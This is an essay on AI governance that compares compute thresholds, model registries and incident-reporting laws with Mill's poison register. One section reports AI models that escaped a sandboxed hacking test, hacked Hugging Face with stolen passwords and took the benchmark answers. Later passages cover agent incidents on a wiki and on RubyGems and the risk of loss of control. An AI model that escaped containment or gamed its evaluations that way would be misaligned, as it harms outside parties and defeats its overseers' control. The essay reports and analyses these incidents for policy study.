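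The coalition's strongest complaint was that nobody had shown the checks would work. It quoted the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse and might cause friction with allies. The committee's members come from the industry that would pay for the checks, but Commerce still needed a better answer than the belief that providers already did much of this. That belief also wouldn't meet Sidgwick's condition that experience must show the rule works.

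However, the committee was considering foreign hackers who misuse internet services in general. A hacker can presumably rent one ordinary server with a stolen identity, but a company negotiating for thousands of chips would find it much harder to use one. The committee's conclusion therefore counts more against checking every small customer than against reporting large training runs.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the department to write the AI rules and the cybersecurity rules separately because they came from different executive orders. It also expected good security practice to prevent more abuse than identity checks would. The proposal partly accommodated this view by allowing exemptions from the identity checks for providers that ran an approved programme for detecting abuse.

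Under such a programme, a provider would look for signs such as unusual account activity, and could respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. Most honest customers would never notice it, which is an advantage on Mill's test. But an honest customer whose activity looked odd could lose his account, and Mill's register gave nobody the power to cut off a buyer. The programme is easiest to justify when the provider acts against an attack that is visibly under way, since Mill would let even a private person step in then.

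The reports of training runs would pass Mill's test for nearly everyone who had to make or appear in one. The identity checks would probably pass for businesses but not for some poor or occasional users. Commerce gave little reason to think that burdening those users would prevent much crime.

### The November 2026 rule

The 2024 proposal never took effect, but the Commerce Department has since issued a stricter rule. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department relied on a 2018 law to act without the usual notice and comment. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

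Before the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its interim final rule on remote access, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the bureau had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover renting out compute.

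The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. If a data centre starts serving such companies after it has received the chips, it needs a licence then. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

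Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers have used widely for training, can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore about 15,800, and the threshold is equal to about 760 H100s:

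12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760

Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. The 2,000 that ByteDance was renting in Norway total six times the threshold. A provider can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the threshold also applies to the total across data centres linked to work as one.

This threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, whereas Egan and Heim's limits the total number of operations. A customer could therefore stay under this threshold and still do a lot of training by computing for longer. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would carry out roughly 10^25 operations in a year.

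The rule contains something like a register. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners, a check that might have connected Spring with ByteDance. The investigation may be the only burden on a customer with no link to an embargoed country, but when a Chinese company wants 1,000 H100s, it is meant to establish that the supplier needs permission.

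The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case. This gives applicants less protection than even Hayek's licences for sellers of poison, which a qualified applicant could go to court to obtain.

Under Mill's register, a buyer who falsely said the poison was for rats still left the police with useful evidence. But a customer who lies about the purpose of the chips could get them without a licence, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A company like ByteDance, which has a real need for recommender systems, could be hard to catch if it used some of the same chips to train something else.

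### Buyers in Singapore and Brazil

The rule also affects buyers with no connection to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because Commerce thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass the chips on. Exporters don't need a licence if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and they report the transaction.

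Two buyers in Singapore can therefore face different rules for the same chips. If the buyer is the local branch of an American bank, the seller only has to file a report, which is a register in Mill's sense. If the buyer is a Singaporean hospital group, the seller needs a licence that officials can refuse, so the purchase depends on permission, as it did for the labourer who needed a certificate to buy rat poison.

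The burden may already be considerable. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) covers a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. If the report is right, some honest buyers there temporarily could not get the chips at all, so this part of the rule fails Mill's test for them.

The Commerce Department has a reason to treat these buyers differently. A register entry in Singapore records the first buyer, which is of limited use if that buyer then ships the chips to China. But a licence doesn't prevent resale either, unless officials can identify dishonest applicants or someone checks on the chips after delivery.

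Identity checks can also be a condition of getting an export licence. The law firm Pillsbury describes US rules for exporting certain AI chips to China and Macau that require the recipient to have its own know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, meant to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The recipient therefore has to keep something like a poison seller's register before it can obtain the chips.

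### Customers whom no court can reach

A register deters only people who think they might be punished. In the deterrence model, a record that identifies the culprit adds almost nothing to the expected penalty if no court can convict him. An English court could presumably have tried Mill's poisoner. But the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 to keep records of foreign customers and exempt Americans, so its register would have covered the people whom American police would find hardest to arrest.

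The records would still have some value. Some foreign governments help American investigators, and the proposal would have the Secretary consider whether a country had a legal assistance treaty with the United States before restricting customers there. A provider could also use its records to close an attacker's other accounts or to warn other providers about him.

A register would be even weaker in the case the November rule addresses. The Bureau of Industry and Security is worried that models trained or run on American chips will support foreign armies and intelligence agencies, for instance by helping them develop weapons or spy on computer networks. A government that wants such a model has no reason to fear being listed in a register. If the bureau is right about the danger, denying that government the compute is likely to work better than recording who rented it.

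That argument supports a licence, but it depends on what a state may do to defend itself against other states, which Mill doesn't discuss in his paragraph on poisons. He does mention Chinese buyers a little earlier in *On Liberty*, where he gives the ban on importing opium into China as another example of interference with the buyer's liberty.

The comparison with opium is inexact. Mill was thinking of people who wanted the drug for themselves, while Commerce wants to prevent harm to others, so he might have judged the chip rule less harshly. But a company in Shanghai that wants 1,000 H100s to train a model that reads X-rays is as innocent as the farmer who buys poison to kill rats, and it now needs a licence when a Norwegian company with the same plan does not. Commerce could reply that American officials have no reliable way to find out what else the Shanghai company trains, or who gets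 the model afterwards.

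## Model registries and reporting thresholds

Checks on cloud customers show who has rented a lot of computing power, but they reveal little about the models trained with it, and they miss developers who own their chips. A model registry would record the models themselves. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that governments set up national registries, because officials knew only what companies had chosen to tell them.

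### What a registry would record

The registry would cover models slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would keep the weights and the data, and officials would treat the descriptions as confidential to protect trade secrets.

Hadfield and her co-authors want officials to know who is building the largest models and who is responsible for them. They expect this to help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls, and write better rules later. They also expect most developers who register to mean no harm, so a developer who avoids registering may deserve a closer look. Bentham similarly wanted courts to treat a missing formality as a ground for suspicion. But officials can only become suspicious of an unregistered model after they find it, and they may be unable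 to find one on a private server until somebody uses it.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues worked with Hadfield on a more detailed design in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Each entry would include the number of parameters (weights), the training compute, the security measures protecting the model, the results of the developer's own tests, and how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The design includes no licence or compulsory safety standards, and developers already know most of what they would report, so the burden is small for a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training.

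These entries do not identify the people who use the model, so this kind of registry is more like a list of arsenic refiners than a druggist's book. It has the same limit as Friedman's list of gun shops.

Both proposals also put a duty on users. Hadfield and her co-authors would make it illegal to use an unregistered model, and they would remove a model from the registry at least when its developer's disclosures were inadequate or deceptive. This still fits the definition of a register as long as any developer who makes full and honest disclosures stays on the list. But an official has to decide whether a disclosure is adequate, and if the developer couldn't appeal to a court, that official could in effect refuse permission.

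Removing a model would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If a hospital used a model to summarise patients' notes, and the government found that the developer had lied about the training data, the hospital would have to stop using the model, however well it worked. Under the Arsenic Act, a dishonest druggist was fined, but his customers could still buy arsenic. McKernon and colleagues also propose fines, set as a percentage of the developer's turnover, but would rely more on the ban on using unregistered models. Mill's concern for the buyer suggests trying the fines first.

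McKernon and colleagues argue that registries are common in other risky industries, but several of their examples go beyond registration. A food business gives the US Food and Drug Administration its name, address and types of food, which is close to a simple register. But the agency also has to approve new drugs before anyone can sell them, and American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins face inspections and background checks. Governments often combine registers with licences, so these examples give little support to the idea that a register would be enough by itself. Hadfield and her co-authors call registration a foundational step wherever policymakers later want licensing. Friedman also predicted that registration would lead to licensing, but he thought this was a reason to be wary of registration.

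### Four reporting laws

Laws so far rely more on reports than on registries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents. Several American states have since required it too.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. The Commission must publish a list of these models, and their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

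The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model and requiring the developer to correct problems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Office can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, which partly addressed the worry that a small model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies also had to report very large groups of connected chips. President Trump revoked the order in January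 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule requiring regular reports, so the order provides little evidence of how well regular reporting would have worked.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Any developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one, and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.

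| Law | What must the developer report? | To whom? | Is it published? | Can anyone refuse permission? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations; serious incidents | European Commission | A list of models; not the incident reports | Not beforehand, but the Commission can later order a model off the market | In force |
| US order of 2023 | Training plans, security and test results above 10^26 | Commerce Department | No | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
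| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, internal risks and critical incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The framework and model reports; incidents only in an anonymous yearly summary | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, model reports and critical incidents | The public and a state office | The framework and model reports | No | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

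The American rules in the table are close to registers as defined here, because a developer that supplies the information can go ahead. The EU's rules are stricter, since the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model after its release. The US federal government has also moved towards checks before release. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful models.

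### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate whether it will cross a threshold before it starts training. Suppose it uses 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and trains for 90 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so suppose they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is

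10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25.

The run would pass the EU's threshold after about 29 days. It would not reach California's, which would take the same chips about 289 days. A real model, Claude 3.7, also fell between the two. At just under 10^26 operations, it was well over the European threshold but slightly under the American ones.

The estimate depends on the assumed 40%. At 30% the total would be 2.3 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10^25. The difference doesn't matter here, but a developer close to a threshold could avoid reporting by assuming a lower percentage.

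If the developer split the work equally among four cloud providers, each would supply about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. If providers had to check customers at 10^25 operations, as in the example of Egan and Heim's scheme, each would get the first warning, at 5 × 10^24, but not the second, at 8 × 10^24, and none would have to finish its checks.

The developer would still have to notify the Commission, because the AI Act counts all the operations that went into the model, whoever supplied them. Splitting the work among providers therefore evades a threshold for sellers, but the developer would have to lie to evade its own. An investigator could expose the lie by adding up the four providers' records, provided he knew which providers to ask. Split purchases of cold medicine were harder to detect, because nobody had to report the total.

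### Is training compute the right thing to count?

The case for counting compute is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and that outsiders can check the figure. They wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that need closer attention, and then look at other evidence.

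Cheaper training makes this filter less reliable. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

That is about a third of the EU's threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading American models of the time.

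Developers can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) describes training several small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written with the company's large R1 model. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, did better on a mathematics competition than an earlier reasoning model with 32 billion. The preamble to the AI Act counts operations used to generate training data, but doesn't mention those used to train the model that generated it. A small distilled model could therefore gain much of a large model's ability and remain far below the threshold.

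A third difficulty is that a model can do better if it uses more compute when it runs, for instance by working through a problem at length or trying it many times. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift in developers' compute from training models to running them could derail regulation based on training thresholds. Someone who used a thousand times as much compute to run a model might be able to do things that another person with the same model couldn't.

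Running models is also getting much cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The price of using a model also depends on chips, software and competition, so this doesn't mean that training needs 13 times less compute every year. But a person with little money can now do things that only a large company could recently afford, and a threshold for training runs doesn't measure that change.

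Lowering the threshold would catch more of the small models, but also more harmless ones. Measuring capabilities directly would be more accurate, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the developer would usually run the tests. Officials would also need more discretion to decide which abilities were dangerous. Although a numerical threshold is crude, it is the kind of general rule that Hayek wanted, because developers can work out for themselves whether it applies to them. The AI Act compromises by letting the Commission change the threshold and add models that fall below it.

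How much these errors matter depends on what a developer above the threshold has to do. If it only has to file a report, including a harmless model wastes some of a large company's time. If it needs permission to continue, the same error could deprive doctors and programmers of a useful model. Training compute therefore seems a reasonable basis for requiring reports, but a poor one for requiring permission. Even a reporting threshold will miss more and more of the models that could do harm unless governments keep revising it.

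### System cards and the word "poison"

AI developers already publish something like Mill's warning label. A system card, which a company releases with a model, describes the model's abilities, testing and known problems. California's reporting rules make part of this practice compulsory.

Mill's reason for labelling poisons applies fairly well to people who use AI models. A programmer who lets a model edit his files cannot wish not to know that it sometimes deletes them. A law that makes the developer tell him does not limit his freedom, because he can ignore the warning and use the model anyway, just as a farmer could buy a packet marked "poison".

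A system card is harder to check than the label on a packet of arsenic, which was a single word that a chemist could verify. The card can run to hundreds of pages, and much of it is the company's judgement of its own tests. The old woman in the village shop left the word "poison" off her packets partly because it would frighten people. An AI company has a similar reason to choose gentler words, and its customers would find it hard to notice.

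A public warning may also help the wrong people, as Carlisle feared a list of poisons would. A system card that explains how well a model breaks into computers could help a criminal choose a model. California deals with this by letting companies remove details from their published documents to protect security and public safety. This is sensible, but if nobody checks what was removed, a company can also leave out details merely because they are embarrassing.

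Since August 2026, the EU has also required chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and has required labels on certain AI-made content. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes several researchers who doubt that this is enough. Lena-Maria Böswald, who studies the digital public sphere, points out that a chatbot can persuade people who know it is an AI system, and that a label doesn't show whether a statement is true.

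Mill would probably accept that limit, since he wanted the buyer to know what was in the bottle and then decide for himself. His claim that nobody could wish not to know is less certain here than it is for poisons, because a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening might prefer not to be reminded that it is a machine.

The most important difference is that Mill's label protects the buyer and his household from an accident, while labels on AI models do nothing to protect outsiders who never bought the model or read its system card.

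### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was such an outsider. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests in order to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in an isolated environment with no direct internet connection.

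The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied program packages to their environment. They used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its servers using stolen passwords and more unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database. OpenAI says the models used substantial compute to get out. A threshold on training compute would not have counted this, because the compute went into running the models.

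Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agent was its own. In that statement and later updates, OpenAI also explained how the models had escaped and which safeguards had been off, and disclosed that the models had used passwords they found exposed online to get into four accounts on other services. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of those services, who might otherwise never have known.

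A registry would have provided very little of this. An entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would have given its size and the results of earlier tests. The design by McKernon and colleagues requires registration only before release, so the prototype would have had no entry, because OpenAI never meant to release it. A report of the incident was useful because it described what the models had done.

OpenAI also reported the incident to the European AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this exemption probably covers the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report it, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption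 excludes testing in the real world, and that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test.

Bastians and Herbosch have the more plausible view of this case because, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out, one of the two models was already for sale in Europe. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for staying silent, which would be a strange result on Mill's principles. The harm principle concerns whether someone harmed others, and the harm to Hugging Face was no smaller because one of the intruding models had never been on the market.

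The American state laws may not have applied either. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

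Each part of that fourth definition is open to dispute. The models got round OpenAI's restrictions, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure hacking, but it was not meant to involve an attack on a real company. It is harder still to say whether one break-in, with no injuries and limited losses, shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't answer such questions before an investigation, and that reports are supposed to supply the information for that investigation. Even a compulsory report needs little more than the date and a short summary.

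### Incidents that came out later

OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before it confirmed it in September. Independent researchers then revealed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online store of free software, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

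Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems with the AI Office. It says the same about the wiki, but this appears to be wrong or out of date. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who had confirmed receiving a report eleven days earlier.

These cases were hard to classify under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code gives companies five days to report a security breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting agents that behave in unintended ways but do no measurable damage. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set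 up an internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The process may well be an improvement, but OpenAI decides what goes through it.

The AI Office's power to request information may prove more valuable than the duty to report. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Euronews article, reports that the office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The office included Anthropic because the company's models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,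 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

The office will need enough people to read what companies send. The Arsenic Act failed largely because nobody checked the shops' books. Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A few dozen people can probably follow the handful of companies that build the most capable models, but they would struggle if the law required thousands of developers to report every odd thing a model did.

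### Reporting on oneself

A company that reports an accident gives evidence against itself, unlike a druggist who recorded someone else's purchase of arsenic.

The two records also differ in what triggers an entry. The druggist had to record every sale of arsenic, so he never had to decide whether a sale was serious enough to write down. A company has to make that decision about each incident, and it usually has a reason to call the incident minor. Requiring notification when a training run passes 10^25 operations leaves less room for judgement.

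We can adapt the deterrence model to show when a company would report an accident. Suppose reporting it costs the company R in bad publicity, lawsuits and time spent with investigators. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability q that the authorities find out and impose a penalty P. Leaving conscience aside, it reports the accident if

R < qP.

California's largest penalty is $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery is one half, the expected penalty is $500,000, which is at most 0.1% of annual revenue for the companies with the fullest duties. Bad publicity could easily cost more. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of discovery makes the expected penalty as much as €30 million. The Commission might well impose much less than the maximum, but the EU still gives companies a stronger financial reason to report.

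Governments can also change the other terms. California protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers, which raises q. Outside researchers, like those who investigated RubyGems, also raise q. A promise not to hold a report against the company lowers R. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Heavy fines for every reported accident would raise R, and regulators would hear about fewer accidents.

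Arnold and Llerena go further and suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove their names. This could help a government learn how often models escape from tests, and why. But the reports would no longer connect a particular person with a particular harm, which is what Mill wanted the poison book to do. Hugging Face needed to know whose models had broken in, and it would not have learned that from an anonymous yearly summary.

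## Whether tracing the culprit is enough when the harm could be catastrophic

Hugging Face survived the attack on its servers and learned who was responsible. Mill's register of poison sales relies on similar conditions. The police are still there to read the druggist's records after a murder, the murderer fears hanging, and the town survives the victim's death.

A much larger disaster might not leave those conditions in place. For example, someone could use AI to help make a virus that kills a great many people, or developers could lose control of an AI system and be unable to stop the harm it does.

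### Trials without survivors, and killers without fear

After an attack that killed a million people, there would still be investigators with every reason to search the records of whoever sold the laboratory supplies or ran the AI model, and they might well convict someone. A conviction would not help the dead, but that is also true of an ordinary poisoning, and Mill relied on the prospect of conviction to deter others.

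Loss of control could be worse, because in the most extreme case nobody would be left to hold a trial. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that no legal system would then survive to collect damages beyond any money the developer had deposited beforehand, but argues that the threat of liability would still help. A developer releasing a system doesn't know whether a failure would be small or total, so the care it takes to avoid paying for a small disaster also makes a total one less likely. According to the paper, this would probably reduce the danger but not remove it.

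A developer who would die with everyone else already has the strongest reason to avoid the disaster, and no penalty can add to it. The danger comes from developers who wrongly think the risk is small, and recording their names in a register doesn't correct that mistake.

Some people might want the disaster enough to accept being caught. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves. He calls this group the "apocalyptic residual", and concludes that deterrence would be inadequate even if every one of them were certain to be caught. In the deterrence model, their gain exceeds the whole penalty, so a better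 register doesn't change their minds.

Bostrom adds that halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Halving the group moves it down by about 0.3 of one of these six ranges, so the chance that the group is large enough falls by about 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 percentage points.

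The essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's residual is also a small group, so the reply works only if the weapon is hard to make or needs many people. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology will ever appear.

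For AI, much depends on what the attacker needs besides the model. Someone with a recipe for a virus still needs equipment, materials and skill, none of which is as common as glass. In such cases, Bostrom suggests much narrower measures, such as background checks on people who work in some biological laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than let anybody buy a DNA-making machine. These measures go further than a poison book, but they affect far fewer people than a limit on AI models would.

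### Companies that could not pay

A company that causes an accident mostly faces lawsuits. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell asks when the law should make the culprit pay after harm occurs and when it should impose safety rules beforehand. His answer depends on whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the culprit could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

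AI developers usually know more about their own models than officials do, which favours waiting until harm occurs and leaving it to the courts. The cost of enforcement favours this too. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily have to check whether people comply even when no harm has occurred, while courts need to examine only those who caused harm. But a catastrophe could cost more than any AI company owns, and if strangers had copied the model many times, the victims might never learn whom to sue.

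Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this into algebra. A company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best x for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h.

But the company has assets of only y, and victims sue with probability q. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is whichever of the two is smaller. Any harm beyond what the company owns drops out of its calculation.

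Suppose a company that spends x million dollars on precautions has a 1/(1 + x) chance of causing an accident. The accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and the company owns $10 billion. (These numbers are invented.) Society would want the company to spend $999 million, which leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000. If victims are certain to sue, the company spends $99 million, which leaves a risk of 1 in 100. If they would sue only a quarter of the time, it spends $49 million and the risk is 1 in 50.

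J. Mark Ramseyer argues in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* that Tokyo Electric built its Fukushima reactors as it did because it would never have had to pay the full cost of a meltdown. Huge earthquakes and tsunamis hit that coast every century, so the risk was not remote.

Safety rules have a weakness too in Shavell's model. The regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the riskier ones. Rules still do better than lawsuits if companies can pay for only a small part of the harm, or if they all pose much the same risk. It is usually best to use both rules and lawsuits. The regulator may also know something about the risk that the companies don't, and can then correct for their underestimates. Officials may well know more than an AI company does about how terrorists make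 weapons.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. An essay in Noema gives the example of a company whose AI system kills a million people. Once the damages for those deaths have bankrupted the company, it has no financial reason to prevent a million more.

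Weil would still rely mainly on lawsuits. In a post for LawAI, he proposes punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for a "near miss", an accident that the company can pay for but that could have been far worse. If there were 100 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, courts could add $10 billion to the damages for each near miss, so that the company paid for the catastrophe in advance. In the example above, one such award would take everything the company owned. Weil concedes that the method has trouble with disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by any warning.

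Compulsory insurance might help with the shortage of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums based on risk make a company pay for its expected losses gradually, before any accident, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes for environmental harm. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) looks to nuclear power as a precedent for AI. But insurers can run out of money too, so insurance raises the limit on what victims can recover but doesn't remove it.

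Shavell's analysis therefore supports setting some safety rules in advance for disasters that would bankrupt a developer. It doesn't show that officials must approve every model, because a rule can require precautions without giving anyone discretion to refuse a model.

### Reading the records in time

A druggist's book could help convict a poisoner even if nobody read it until after the victim had died. To prevent the murder, somebody with the authority to act would have had to read the entry before the victim took the poison and see that it was suspicious. Each shop kept its own book, so a policeman looking for suspicious purchases would have had to go from shop to shop.

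Computers make the reading easier, but most of the people they flag will be innocent. Suppose a million people use an AI model, and ten of them are planning a mass killing. Suppose also that a program flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will report about 10,000 people, of whom nine are planning a mass killing.

A flag that is wrong more than 99.9% of the time doesn't show that anyone is "evidently preparing to commit a crime", as Mill requires before others may step in. It could justify a closer look at the account. If the user was asking how to spread a virus through an airport, the company could cut him off and call the police. The register would have prompted the check, but the reason for stopping him would be what he was visibly doing.

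Checking large training runs is more manageable, because there are few of them and an official could read every report. But it is hard to know what to look for. If a developer is about to lose control of a system, nobody is preparing a crime, and the developer may have honestly reported what it expects to happen.

Mill's example of the unsafe bridge is a better comparison for this case. He would let a man who had been warned risk his own life by crossing it, but the developer of a risky AI system also puts everyone else at risk, without their consent. Mill's reason for leaving the man alone therefore doesn't protect the developer, and officials with good evidence of serious danger could stop the project without waiting for certainty.

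Bostrom takes the idea of early warning much further. He argues that if individuals could easily destroy cities, states would need to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing to do so. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officials review what it finds. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's income. It would take years to build, so a government that waited for a clear threat might start too late.

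Bostrom doesn't judge overall whether such a system should be built, and he recognises that it could help a despot stay in power. A comment on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that critics often read him as making a broader claim than he does. But he expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Mill's allowance for stopping a visible criminal can't justify imprisoning those innocent people.

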